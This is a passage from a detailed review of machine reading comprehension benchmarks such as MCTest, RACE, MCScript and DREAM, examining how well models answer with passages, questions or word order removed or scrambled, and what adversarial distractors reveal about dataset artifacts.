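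The share of answers found in the most similar sentence fits the way the questions were collected. Among the four benchmarks, it is highest for MCTest, whose workers wrote questions with the story in view, and lowest for MCScript, whose question writers saw no story. MCTest's passages average 18 sentences, so a random sentence would contain the answer roughly 5% of the time, and the actual share is about six times that. MCScript's passages average about 12 sentences, which gives a chance rate of roughly 9%, and the actual share is about twice that. In SQuAD, where the answer is always a stretch of the passage, the share is 76%.

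When the most similar sentence contained the answer, the reader did almost as well with that sentence alone as with the whole passage. One sentence may be enough to answer these questions, or the reader may have made little use of the passage in either case. The reader did no better on these questions than on the others, although it should have if it was finding and using the sentence. Testing the reader on a randomly chosen sentence would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Sugawara and colleagues did not report such a test.

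#### How the "hard" questions were selected

Sugawara and colleagues used these two experiments to split questions into easy and hard. They counted a question as hard if neither its first two words nor the sentence most similar to it was enough to find the answer. Systems scored very low on the hard questions, which Sugawara and colleagues took as a sign that researchers may overestimate such systems.

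| | MCTest | RACE | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the reader got wrong with two words | 66.1% | 62.3% | 28.9% |
| Questions classed as hard | 62.4% | 58.8% | 27.1% |
| Score on the hard questions, full input | 4.3% | 23.5% | 28.7% |
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

All three scores are below chance, which the selection of the hard questions can explain but difficulty alone can't. Suppose a program picked an option at random for each question and repeated that answer whenever it was given the question again. The questions it got wrong would form the hard group, and it would score 0% on them the second time, even if every question were equally difficult. This partly applies to the Gated-Attention Reader, whose answers often stay the same when the rest of the question is restored.

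The hard group also depended almost entirely on which questions the reader got wrong with two words. In each dataset, about 94% of those questions ended up in the hard group, so the sentence condition removed very few.

For MCTest, this is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A third of the answers were in the most similar sentence, so the condition should have removed far more questions. The figures fit the stated definition only if the reader got 89% of those questions right from two words, though it got 33% of them right with the full question. Sugawara and colleagues may have used a stricter test of whether a sentence contained the answer when they split the questions.

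The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how difficult the hard questions are for other systems. The labels do suggest some real difference, since hard questions more often needed several sentences or clauses to answer. Sugawara and colleagues advised against turning the hard questions into a new benchmark because the selection could introduce new biases. A fairer test of the questions' difficulty would use one model to select them and an unrelated model to answer them.

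## Answering without the passage or the question

Cutting a question to its first two words still leaves the passage and the options. Other researchers removed the whole passage, the whole question, or both. If a program beats chance without the passage, it must have found clues in the questions or the options. These studies differ in whether they removed the text during training, testing or both, which affects the scores and what they mean.

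### Three ways to run the experiment

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* trains BERT on complete questions and then tests it on questions with text missing. It counts a question as solvable without the passage if BERT answers correctly both with and without it. A wrong answer without the passage is only weak evidence that the question requires it, because another model might answer correctly, and BERT may do badly simply because its training included no empty passages. The design therefore probably understates how many questions a program can guess. A single correct guess also proves little, so only accuracy above chance counts as evidence.

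Si and colleagues instead removed text from the training questions and, by their description, left the test questions complete. A high score shows that BERT can learn from training examples without passages how to pick correct answers. It doesn't strictly show that BERT can answer "without even reading" the passage, as they put it, because the test includes the passage. BERT might make some use of it, or the unfamiliar text might lower its score.

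Berzak and colleagues removed the same text in training and testing. Their design is the cleanest test of a dataset, because it measures how well a model trained on only the remaining text can predict the correct answer. But the result doesn't show how a model trained with passages reaches its answers.

All three studies removed the passages from RACE. The figures for Si and colleagues combine RACE-M and RACE-H, weighted by number of test questions.

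| Study | Model | Passage in training | Passage in test | Score with full input | Score with passage removed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity* | BERT | Yes | No | 68.8% | 41.0% | 37% |
| Si and colleagues | BERT | No | Yes | 67.9% | 50.5% | 60% |
| Berzak and colleagues | RoBERTa | No | No | 82.9% | 47.1% | 38% |

The two BERT models do about equally well with full input, but with partial input one keeps 37% of its above-chance accuracy and the other keeps 60%. Comparing datasets across studies with different designs would therefore be misleading.

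### BERT trained on incomplete questions

Only Si and colleagues covered all four tests. The table gives their scores, with the retained share in brackets.

| Test | Full input | Passage removed | Question removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 74.7% | 38.7% (28%) | 61.7% (74%) | 31.8% (14%) |
| MC500 | 69.3% | 38.7% (31%) | 59.5% (78%) | 38.3% (30%) |
| RACE-M | 75.6% | 48.1% (46%) | 57.7% (65%) | 41.9% (33%) |
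| RACE-H | 64.7% | 51.5% (67%) | 57.8% (83%) | 45.3% (51%) |
| MCScript | 87.7% | 76.8% (71%) | 84.5% (92%) | 72.5% (60%) |
| MCScript2.0 (development portion) | 83.9% | 73.6% (70%) | 80.2% (89%) | 68.1% (53%) |
| DREAM | 62.8% | 41.9% (29%) | 62.2% (98%) | 41.5% (28%) |

Script-based questions, which are meant to be answered from everyday knowledge, can account for only part of the 76.8% on MCScript. They make up about 27% of the test portion. A program that answered all of them correctly and guessed blindly on the rest would score

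0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 63.5%

To reach 76.8%, BERT must also have answered at least 68% of the text-based questions correctly, even though their answers are supposed to come from the story. It did this by guessing, unless the passages in the test portion helped.

A likely explanation is that many of MCScript's questions have a standard answer, some recur in the test portion, and many of the wrong answers that workers wrote were implausible. BERT reached 72.5% after training on the options alone, so it hardly needed the question to tell a normal answer from an odd one. Adversarial filtering did not solve this in MCScript2.0, probably because the filter's simple classifier could not recognise odd answers as well as BERT can.

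Given only the options, BERT scored only about three points higher on MC500 than a baseline that always chooses the longest option. On RACE-H it scored 16 points higher than that baseline, so RACE's options must contain clues other than length.

On DREAM, training without the questions lowered BERT's score by 0.6 points, well within random variation for about 2,000 test questions. BERT had apparently learned to pick whichever option best fits the dialogue. This works when the distractors are false. In the item about the history test, for example, the dialogue alone shows which of the three subjects is right. The question matters when a distractor is true but doesn't answer it, like the lunch that Tom had at school.

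However, BERT's 62.8% is a modest score. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) reached 86.0% on DREAM with ELECTRA trained on RACE++, which adds college-level questions to RACE. BERT therefore missed many items that a better model can answer, and the 98% figure is no evidence that those items can be answered without the question.

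Interrogatives, words such as "who" and "how", contribute little by themselves. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity*, BERT scored 61.6% on MCTest with no question, 64.1% with only the interrogatives, and 87.8% with the full question. The rest of the question therefore mattered a good deal, at least to a model trained with complete questions.

### How RoBERTa and people guess

Berzak and colleagues compared RACE with their own dataset, OneStopQA. They paid crowd workers to guess the answers to 648 items from each dataset without seeing the passages. Three people guessed on each item, and they earned a bonus for every correct guess.

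| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa, passage removed | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa, question removed | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa, both removed | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| People, passage removed | 39.3% | 31.9% |

Berzak and colleagues wrote that 22% of RoBERTa's performance on RACE could come from patterns in the questions and answers. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the model's accuracy without the passage (47.1%) and chance (25%). It amounts to 38% of the model's above-chance accuracy with the passage. The equivalent share for OneStopQA is 20%, so careful design and trial guessing by people roughly halved the problem.

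OneStopQA is easier than RACE to answer without the question. Berzak and colleagues say this is because its correct answers are always stated in the passage or follow directly from it. A program can therefore look for the option that the passage supports. This takes some understanding of the passage, so success without the question is less damaging to a reading test than success without the passage. The question still helped RoBERTa reject options based on an irrelevant part of the text. It chose such options 13.3% of the time without the question and 3.0% with it.

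People and RoBERTa seem to guess in different ways. People did better on RACE's middle school questions (42.8%) than on its high school questions (37.8%), whereas RoBERTa did about equally well on both. On RACE, people and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the questions, and on OneStopQA on 12%. Berzak and colleagues called this overlap fairly small. It is almost exactly what we would expect if the two sets of guesses had nothing to do with each other:

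0.471 × 0.393 = 18.5%  and  0.372 × 0.319 = 11.9%

They suggested that RoBERTa had used the training questions to learn statistical patterns that people have trouble spotting. The human participants could learn only from two practice questions and the feedback after each guess.

### Wording, knowledge and badly fitting options

At least three things could help a guesser. Correct answers may differ from distractors in wording, for example in length. The guesser may already know the answer. A distractor may also fit the question so badly that anyone can reject it.

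Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, argued that wording patterns in a dataset can't be the whole explanation. They trained ELECTRA on different parts of the RACE++ questions and tested each version on the same parts of other questions. They also tested the models on CosmosQA, a reading test focused on commonsense that also has four options per question.

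| Input in training and testing | RACE++ | CosmosQA, after training on RACE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 21.4% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 54.6% |
| Everything | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The model given only the options scored below chance on CosmosQA, so what it had learned about the wording of correct answers in RACE++ did not help there. The model also given the questions lost only about three points, so its success on CosmosQA must come mainly from something that holds outside RACE++, such as world knowledge or skill at matching answers to questions.

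Some of the wording clues in RACE++ do carry over to other tests. On ReClor, a graduate-level test of logical reasoning, the RACE++ model scored 34.0% from the options alone and 34.8% with the questions added. A model trained only on CosmosQA's questions and options scored 38.7% on RACE++, compared with 57.3% for one trained on RACE++'s own questions and options. The gap may partly reflect patterns specific to RACE++, but the RACE++ model also had four times as many training questions.

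Some questions test facts that a reader may already know. One asks whom the charity Make-A-Wish helps, and the options are sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. Another asks what Google is mainly used for. Others depend on vocabulary, such as whether "scorched" is closest in meaning to burned, cut, enlarged or bent. Being able to answer without the passage defeats the purpose of a machine reading test, although a teacher writing an English exam may have wanted to test whether students knew the word "scorched".

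Badly fitting options give a different kind of clue. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can reject David without the passage but still has to choose among three names. This kind of clue is hard to separate from world knowledge, because the reader has to know that David is usually a man's name. Success on CosmosQA doesn't show which kind was used either, because both would work on any dataset.

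#### Measuring how much a guesser can rule out

Liusie and colleagues measured such partial progress with the effective number of options:

N = 2^H,  where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the probability the model gives to option y, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all four options are equally probable, H is 2 and N is 4. If the model gives David zero probability and the other three names equal probability, N is 3. If it gives one option all the probability, N is 1. Without passages, ELECTRA gave nearly all the probability to one option on many RACE++ questions, and that option was usually correct. On others, N was between 2 and 3.

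Three graduate students then answered the 100 questions on which ELECTRA was most certain and the 100 on which it was least certain, again without passages. They got 91.7% of the first group right and 31.7% of the second. So people can also use the model's clues, at least on the questions where it is most confident.

Liusie and colleagues picked the extremes from more than 5,600 test questions, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the unrelated guesses that Berzak and colleagues found. The overall overlap between people's and RoBERTa's correct guesses could be small if the questions that anyone can guess are a small part of the dataset and RoBERTa gets most of its other correct guesses from patterns that people miss. The students may also have known more, or tried harder, than the crowd workers.

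Liusie and colleagues also estimated how much each passage contributes, by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it:

I = H(without passage) − H(with passage)

Seeing the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 69 points on the 50 questions with the highest values and by about 25 points on the 50 with the lowest. The guesser did badly on the few questions with negative values. According to Liusie and colleagues, the passages for these questions contradict what is normally true, so general knowledge leads to a wrong answer. Such questions are a good test of reading because a program has to rely on the passage instead of general knowledge.

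A test writer could use such a guesser to find questions that need better distractors. For a similar reason, *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), a study of German reading questions written by language models, recommends measuring how easily people or models can guess the answers. In that study, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both tended to write questions that were easy to guess.

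### Whether RACE is really easier to guess than DREAM

The retained shares in Si and colleagues' results suggest that RACE-H and MCScript depend far less on their passages than MC500 and DREAM do. But RACE has far more training questions than DREAM or MC500, and a guesser can learn fainter patterns from more examples, so some of the difference could come from the amount of training data rather than the questions.

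The share of accuracy a model retains without passages may depend partly on how it was trained. BERT's retained share is 46% on RACE-M and 67% on RACE-H. RoBERTa, which was trained on RACE as a whole, has shares of 35% and 40%, a much smaller gap. RACE-H has about two and a half times as many training questions as RACE-M, which would explain BERT's larger gap if Si and colleagues trained a separate model on each part.

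In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity*, the model for MCTest was first trained on RACE, so it had seen at least as many questions as the model for RACE. Without passages, it scored 32.5% on MCTest, a retained share of 12%, compared with 37% for the RACE model. A lack of training data therefore can't be the main reason MCTest is hard to guess. A more likely reason is that general knowledge helps little with fictional stories.

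Raina and colleagues trained a model on RACE++ without passages and tested it on both RACE++ and DREAM. It scored 59.1% on RACE++ and 46.1% on DREAM. Compared with the same team's full-input model, the retained shares are 55% and 24%. Using one model for both benchmarks removes the difference in training size, but the model has an advantage on RACE++ because it trained on questions from the same source.

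This guesser was trained on RACE++, so CosmosQA is as unfamiliar to it as DREAM. It scored 52.8% on CosmosQA, a retained share of 58%. It can therefore do well on unfamiliar questions when they contain the right clues, and DREAM seems to contain fewer of them. A better test would train guessers on equal numbers of questions from each dataset and compare how fast they improve.

The number of options also affects the comparison. Suppose a guesser has a 60% chance of recognising each distractor as wrong, independently of the others, and picks at random among the options that remain. If the full-input model were perfect, the guesser's retained share would be 60% with two options, 48% with three and 39% with four, even though the distractors are equally bad in each case. This raises MCScript's share relative to the others, because it has only two options per question. But the effect is much too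 small to explain the whole gap between 71% on MCScript and 29% on DREAM, and it can't explain why RACE-H, with four options, has a higher share than DREAM, with three.

Finally, a retained share can rise because the model scores poorly with the full input. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports results for professionally written English exams at four levels. Without passages, the system scored between 48.6% and 51.4% at every level. With passages, it scored 90.4% at the easiest level and only 56.9% at the second hardest. The retained share is therefore much higher for the harder exam, more likely because the system could not understand the passages than because the questions depend less on them. RACE-H may have a milder form of this problem, since BERT with full input scored 11 points lower on it than on RACE-M.

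The criticism of RACE and MCScript is weaker after these corrections, but it still holds. Both contain many questions that a program can guess, and RACE is easier to guess than MCTest and probably DREAM. The exact share of guessable questions depends heavily on the model and the training data, not just on the dataset.

### Prompted models and the missing question

Testing prompted models is a useful way to check whether RACE's clues are general. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models, including several versions of Google's Gemini. The models answered with little or no written reasoning. On average, they lost 43% of their accuracy on RACE when the passages were removed.

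With passages, the models averaged about 91%, so they must have scored roughly 52% without them. Their retained share was therefore about 41%, close to RoBERTa's 38%, although RoBERTa had been trained on RACE specifically to guess answers. This suggests that general clues are enough to guess the answers to many RACE questions, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models used general knowledge or remembered the questions.

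Eltahir and colleagues also pooled the options of four questions about the same passage into one list of 16 and had the models assign an answer from it to each question. Without the passage, accuracy fell by 37%, from about 76% to roughly 48%. A random assignment would get about 6% right, and eliminating weak distractors from the pool at random would not reach 48% either. But a model can learn something about the passage from the other questions, and options written for the same question often resemble each other, so it may first find a question's own four options and then eliminate the weak ones.

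For another reading test, QuALITY, Eltahir and colleagues first removed the questions that at least two of three models could answer without the passage. They did not do this for RACE because it would have left too few questions per passage.

#### Is a correct guess a shortcut?

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat successful guessing as a basic fault of multiple choice. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on answer options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. They take this to show that right and wrong options differ statistically, so a program can tell them apart without being able to produce an answer itself.

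The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning evidently lets a model use patterns that it doesn't use when only prompted. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a model to guess answers if they want to find out what clues a test contains, and prompt one to see which of those clues it uses without special training. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full question might not use these clues at all.

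Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether language models rely too much on the answer options when they also have the question. They collected 820 commonsense questions designed to expose such reliance, and none of the 12 models they tried showed it. This weakens the inference that a model that can guess from the options alone does so when it also has the question, at least for that kind of question.

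A separate defence is that a guess can involve real reasoning. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that four language models, given only the options, beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 tests. To check for memorised answers, they replaced all four options with the correct one, so only a model that remembered the right letter could succeed. The models did hardly better than the baseline. They then had the models guess the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases from ARC, a school science test, one model guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

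Newer models answer more reliably without the passage or the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. The models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns and tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question on ARC, it matched the original 83% of the time if the model then chose correctly and 9% of the time if it chose wrongly. Superficial cues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers.

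They also found correct answers reached for superficial reasons. One question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. Changing the options this way gives direct evidence of how the model chose its answer, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

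*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a shortcut only when models choose correctly from the options alone and fail to infer the original question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could guess the answers to 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. If this rule is right, the share of questions that models can guess greatly overstates the share that are faulty.

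The rule makes sense for a science test, because a model that works out the missing question and then answers it from knowledge of science has used the knowledge that the test is about. The rule does not apply to most reading questions. A model that infers that a RACE question is about Make-A-Wish, and knows whom the charity helps, has still not read the passage, so its answer is no evidence of the skill that RACE was meant to test.

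Among the four tests, only MCScript's script-based questions were meant to measure everyday knowledge. But answering them correctly without the story doesn't show that a model can recognize when a story requires that knowledge or describes something unusual.

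## Answering from scrambled or altered text

Removing the whole passage shows whether a program needs it to answer the questions. To find out which features of the passage the program relies on, researchers disrupt one at a time, for example by shuffling the words.

### Removing one feature at a time

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* pairs each of 12 reading skills with a change to the text that removes what the skill works on. To test whether a question requires a reader to follow how sentences connect, for example, the researchers shuffled the sentences. Let x be a question with its passage and options, y its correct answer and f(x) the model's choice, and let σ(x) be the same question after the change. Then

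if f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, the question does not require the skill

If even one model can solve a question without the text features that a skill relies on, the question does not require that skill. A model's failure is much weaker evidence that the skill is required, since another model might not need the missing features.

A correct answer from altered text doesn't necessarily show that the question can be answered without the skill being tested. The answer may be a lucky guess, or the reader may still be able to use the skill. The test for causal reasoning removes words such as "because" and "therefore", but a reader can work out that rain drove a dog indoors without either word.

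The table gives BERT's scores on the development questions, with retained shares in brackets. As in the tests without passages, BERT was trained on unaltered questions.

| Passage given to BERT | MCTest | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| Causal words dropped | 87.5% (100%) | 68.2% (99%) |
| Pronouns dropped | 86.6% (98%) | 68.3% (99%) |
| Logical words dropped, such as "not", "every" and "if" | 85.3% (96%) | 67.7% (97%) |
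| Numbers replaced with random ones | 85.0% (96%) | 67.8% (98%) |
| Sentence order shuffled | 82.5% (92%) | 66.8% (95%) |
| Content words only | 80.3% (88%) | 62.0% (84%) |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70.6% (73%) | 59.7% (79%) |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 50.3% (40%) | 52.1% (62%) |
| All passage words shuffled | 47.2% (35%) | 51.7% (61%) |
| Function words only | 32.2% (11%) | 43.2% (42%) |
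| Every word replaced with a code | 25.3% (0%) | 26.1% (3%) |

The researchers concluded that most of the questions BERT can answer do not necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning. The scores for shuffled sentences and for content words support this. The smallest drops are weaker evidence because MCTest's development portion has 320 questions, so the 1.2 points that BERT lost without pronouns are about four questions.

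Content words often carry the meaning of a simple sentence by themselves. In the story of James the Turtle, "pulled all the pudding off the shelves" becomes roughly "pulled pudding shelves" when the function words are removed, and any reader can guess the rest. If a question can only be answered by guessing the missing words, it still requires them. The researchers looked for such cases in a sample of 20 RACE questions. They could guess the missing function words in three of them, but those words weren't needed to answer any of the three.

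For the last row, the researchers replaced each word with a code such as "noun17", using the same code wherever the word recurred in a passage, and trained BERT on the coded text. Its accuracy fell to chance. They said this was because the options share too few words with the passage for matching to work, but that can't fully explain the result on MCTest. The sliding window, which scores above 50% on MCTest, uses only which words are the same and how often they occur. Coding preserves this information as long as the options get the same codes, so BERT's failure doesn't show that the questions are unsolvable in this form.

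#### Why shuffling hurts MCTest more

Shuffling all the words in a passage lowers BERT's score by 40.6 points on MCTest but only 17.1 on RACE. Much of the difference arises because BERT answers more of RACE correctly without the passages, scoring 41.0% compared with 32.5% on MCTest. The passages therefore add 55.3 points on MCTest but only 27.8 on RACE. When words were shuffled only within sentences, BERT kept about the same share of this gain on both benchmarks, 69% on MCTest and 67% on RACE. When the whole passage was shuffled, it kept 27% on MCTest and 38% on RACE.

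The researchers suggested that MCTest's small vocabulary makes its questions depend more on context. Its rule about distractors is another likely cause. The question about what James pulled off the shelves has four options that all occur in the story. Shuffling within sentences leaves "pudding" in the same sentence as "shelves". Shuffling the whole story separates them, while all four options remain in the text. In RACE, some distractors have nothing to do with the article, so knowing which words occur in it still helps. The distractor rule applied only to MC500, but the researchers combined MC500 with MC160, so the rule's contribution can't be determined from their scores.

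### People and BERT on the same 20 questions

The researchers also used the sample of 20 RACE questions to compare BERT with people. BERT had answered all 20 correctly from the full text. The researchers judged a question solvable by people if the altered passage still contained a reasonable basis for the answer.

| Change to the passage | Solvable by people | Answered correctly by BERT |
|---|---|---|
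| Content words only | 19 (95%) | 18 (90%) |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 15 (75%) | 17 (85%) |
| All passage words shuffled | 6 (30%) | 15 (75%) |
| Every word replaced with a code | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) |

One of the passages is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who starts class by calling up each student for admiration and a high five. The question asks what we can learn about him, and the correct answer is that he praises his students one by one. The researchers considered the question unsolvable for people once the words were shuffled, but BERT still answered it correctly. They suspected BERT had used clues in the options and in how the options relate to the passage.

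With only 20 questions, a score of 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and a score of 15 with one from about 51% to 91%. The nine-question gap between them is probably not due to chance, but the gaps of one and two questions in the first two rows could easily be.

The comparison also favours BERT because it got credit for lucky guesses, while people got credit only when the passage supported the answer. On the whole development portion, BERT scored 60% as high without passages as with them. If the questions it guessed correctly were mostly ones it could also answer with the passage, it could have answered about 12 of these 20 without the passage. Most of its advantage over people may come from guessing, and little of it from any special ability to read scrambled text.

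### Training on scrambled text

Si and colleagues again altered the training data but not the test data, this time by shuffling the words of the passages, the questions or both. The brackets show the retained share for shuffled passages.

| Test | Normal training | Passages shuffled | Questions shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 74.7% | 60.2% (71%) | 70.8% | 60.8% |
| MC500 | 69.3% | 50.8% (58%) | 62.9% | 49.2% |
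| RACE-M | 75.6% | 63.2% (75%) | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| RACE-H | 64.7% | 56.6% (80%) | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| MCScript | 87.7% | 86.5% (97%) | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| MCScript2.0 (development portion) | 83.9% | 81.6% (93%) | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| DREAM | 62.8% | 46.8% (46%) | 50.5% | 41.2% |

Scrambling every training passage in MCScript lowered BERT's score by only 1.2 points. Si and colleagues concluded that BERT does not need correct syntax to solve these tests, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that BERT can learn how to choose answers from scrambled examples. The test passages were not scrambled, and BERT had seen a lot of normal English in pretraining, so it may well have used word order to answer the questions.

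*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity* also reports that BERT scored 55.3% on MCTest and 54.7% on RACE when both the training and test passages were fully shuffled, compared with 47.2% and 51.7% when only the test passages were shuffled. Some of the original drop therefore came from BERT's unfamiliarity with scrambled text rather than from the loss of information.

DREAM seems to depend on word order more than the other tests. This would make sense, because many of its distractors attach a detail to the wrong speaker, and shuffling destroys the record of who said what. However, BERT scored 62.2% after training with no questions and only 50.5% after training with shuffled ones. It could have matched the higher score by ignoring the shuffled questions, so the second training run evidently found a poor solution. The same may have happened with the shuffled passages, so the 46.8% score on them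 is weak evidence about DREAM itself.

### Adding unreadable text

Si and colleagues also trained BERT normally and then added nonsense to the test questions. In one version, they joined the question to its distractors, shuffled the words and put the result at the end of the passage. In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes up at 7:00, and the question asks for the time. The options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock", and the added string is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" A person would have no reason to change their answer, but the passage now contains the distractor's words.

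A second version replaced every distractor with the scrambled words of a random sentence from the passage. For a RACE-H question about why Jenny stays at home, the correct answer is that she doesn't have a job, and one of the distractors became "is tired often . day a 's work after He very". A third version used scrambled copies of the correct answer as distractors.

| Test | Chance level | Normal test | Nonsense added to passage | Distractors from a scrambled sentence | Distractors from the scrambled answer |
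|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 25.0% | 74.7% | 32.1% | 37.1% | 68.8% |
| MC500 | 25.0% | 69.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% | 63.6% |
| RACE-M | 25.0% | 75.6% | 41.0% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| RACE-H | 25.0% | 64.7% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 87.7% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 55.6% |
| MCScript2.0 (development portion) | 50.0% | 83.9% | 41.2% | 15.4% | 52.1% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 42.0% | 30.6% | 41.2% |

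On MCScript, BERT scored a scrambled sentence higher than the correct answer in more than 85% of questions. MCScript's rule that correct answers should share few words with the story probably contributed, since a distractor made entirely of the story's words will nearly always match the text more closely.

Si and colleagues concluded from such results that BERT relies heavily on matching keywords and can't detect correct word order. The last column contradicts the claim about word order. Every option there has the same words as the correct answer, so a program that ignored order would score at chance. BERT scored 68.8% on MC160 and 44.1% on RACE-H, so it used word order, at least within the options. The scores near chance on MCScript are partly unavoidable, because a one-word answer such as "yes" is the same after scrambling.

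These tests are evidence about BERT more than about the datasets. Jenny's question may be a good test of reading in its original form, which doesn't contain the nonsense that misleads BERT. The datasets matter indirectly, because none of their training questions contain nonsense that a model has to learn to reject.

### Later tests on RACE

Sensible text can mislead a model too. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* describes a search through 8,372 options from other RACE questions for "magnet options", which models choose regardless of the question. The strongest were combinations such as "all the above". Replacing one distractor in each question with "A, B and C" cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.6% to 29.7%.

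Such a model scores each option separately, so it can't check whether A, B and C are all true. It can only learn how often an option of this kind is correct. If exam writers mostly include it when it is the answer, choosing it usually works on RACE but fails badly on the altered questions. Ordinary statements had a weaker effect, with "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" lowering RoBERTa's score to 79.8%. Twenty people who answered 20 questions were not misled. They got 90% of the unaltered questions and 94% of the altered ones right.

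The preference for particular magnets seems to come from training on RACE, because a model's preferences before fine-tuning did not predict those afterwards. More training can also remove this preference. Adding an irrelevant fifth option to every training question raised the smaller BERT model's score against "A, B and C" from 9.4% to 57.6% and hardly changed its normal accuracy. Because the weakness is so easy to repair, it is weak evidence of how hard RACE's passages are to understand.

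Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built AdvRACE, which consists of four altered copies of the RACE test portion:

- Two misleading sentences in the passage. In a story about Everett, who wants to persuade a councillor to pay for a skateboard park, one of them is "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." It combines a changed version of the question with one of its distractors.
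- Spelling errors in important words, such as "pakring" for "parking".
- New distractors taken from the passage by a model that had learned to find likely answers.
- New distractors written by a language model.

Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each version. Their scores leave out the few questions that they considered invalid.

| Test portion | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
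|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 100.0% |
| Misleading sentences | 25.5% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Spelling errors | 48.8% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 94.0% |
| Distractors from the passage | 32.9% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
| Distractors from a language model | 56.3% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 93.9% |

The misleading sentences reduced BERT's score to chance but lowered ALBERT's by only 17 points, so BERT's failures don't reliably predict how later models behave. Distractors taken from the passage were the hardest for RoBERTa and ALBERT. Some of these distractors are faulty. For Everett's question, the new options include the single word "provide" and a fragment about repairing the fence, which he does propose as part of his plan. The annotators still answered nearly all questions with passage distractors correctly, so faulty distractors can explain only a small part of the drop in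 the models' scores.

### When a model can repair the text

These experiments rely on the model being unable to restore what the researchers removed, an assumption that language models have made less safe. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside the words of about 1,000 DREAM dialogues. "How long have you been teaching" became "owH goln veah uyo eben ehctnaig". OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted without any examples, scored 96.7% on the original dialogues and 87.4% on the scrambled ones. It scored 46.5% when random letters replaced the original ones, so it was clearly using the scrambled text to answer. Given scrambled news sentences, it could write out the originals almost perfectly.

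Other models of the time could not recover the words as GPT-4 did. Meta's Llama-2-70b fell from 93.3% to 54.3%, not far above the 47.9% it scored with random letters. Because GPT-4 had recovered the words, its score of 87.4% doesn't show that DREAM's questions can be answered without readable words.

Scrambling the letters within words doesn't test word order, because the words stay in place. But a strong model may be able to rebuild a shuffled sentence in a similar way. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) raises this possibility after finding that shuffling the words of supporting facts barely changed language models' accuracy. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), recent models could still extract many answers to maths problems from worked reasoning whose words were in random order. Shuffling words across a whole passage is harder to undo, because many different stories can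 use the same words. A high score is therefore better evidence that a question doesn't need word order when the whole passage is shuffled than when words are shuffled only within each sentence.

#### Putting the passage last

Newer models can also lose accuracy on RACE when every word is intact. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 small open models with the passage placed before or after the question and options. Putting the passage last lowered average accuracy from 74.3% to 49.6% on RACE-M and from 69.5% to 48.8% on RACE-H.

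Most language models process text from left to right, so they can encode each word using only that word and the ones before it. If the options come before the passage, the model encodes them without any information from the passage and then has to compare the two in a single step just before it answers. Repeating the options after the passage raised the RACE-H score from 48.8% to 59.7%, which supports this explanation.

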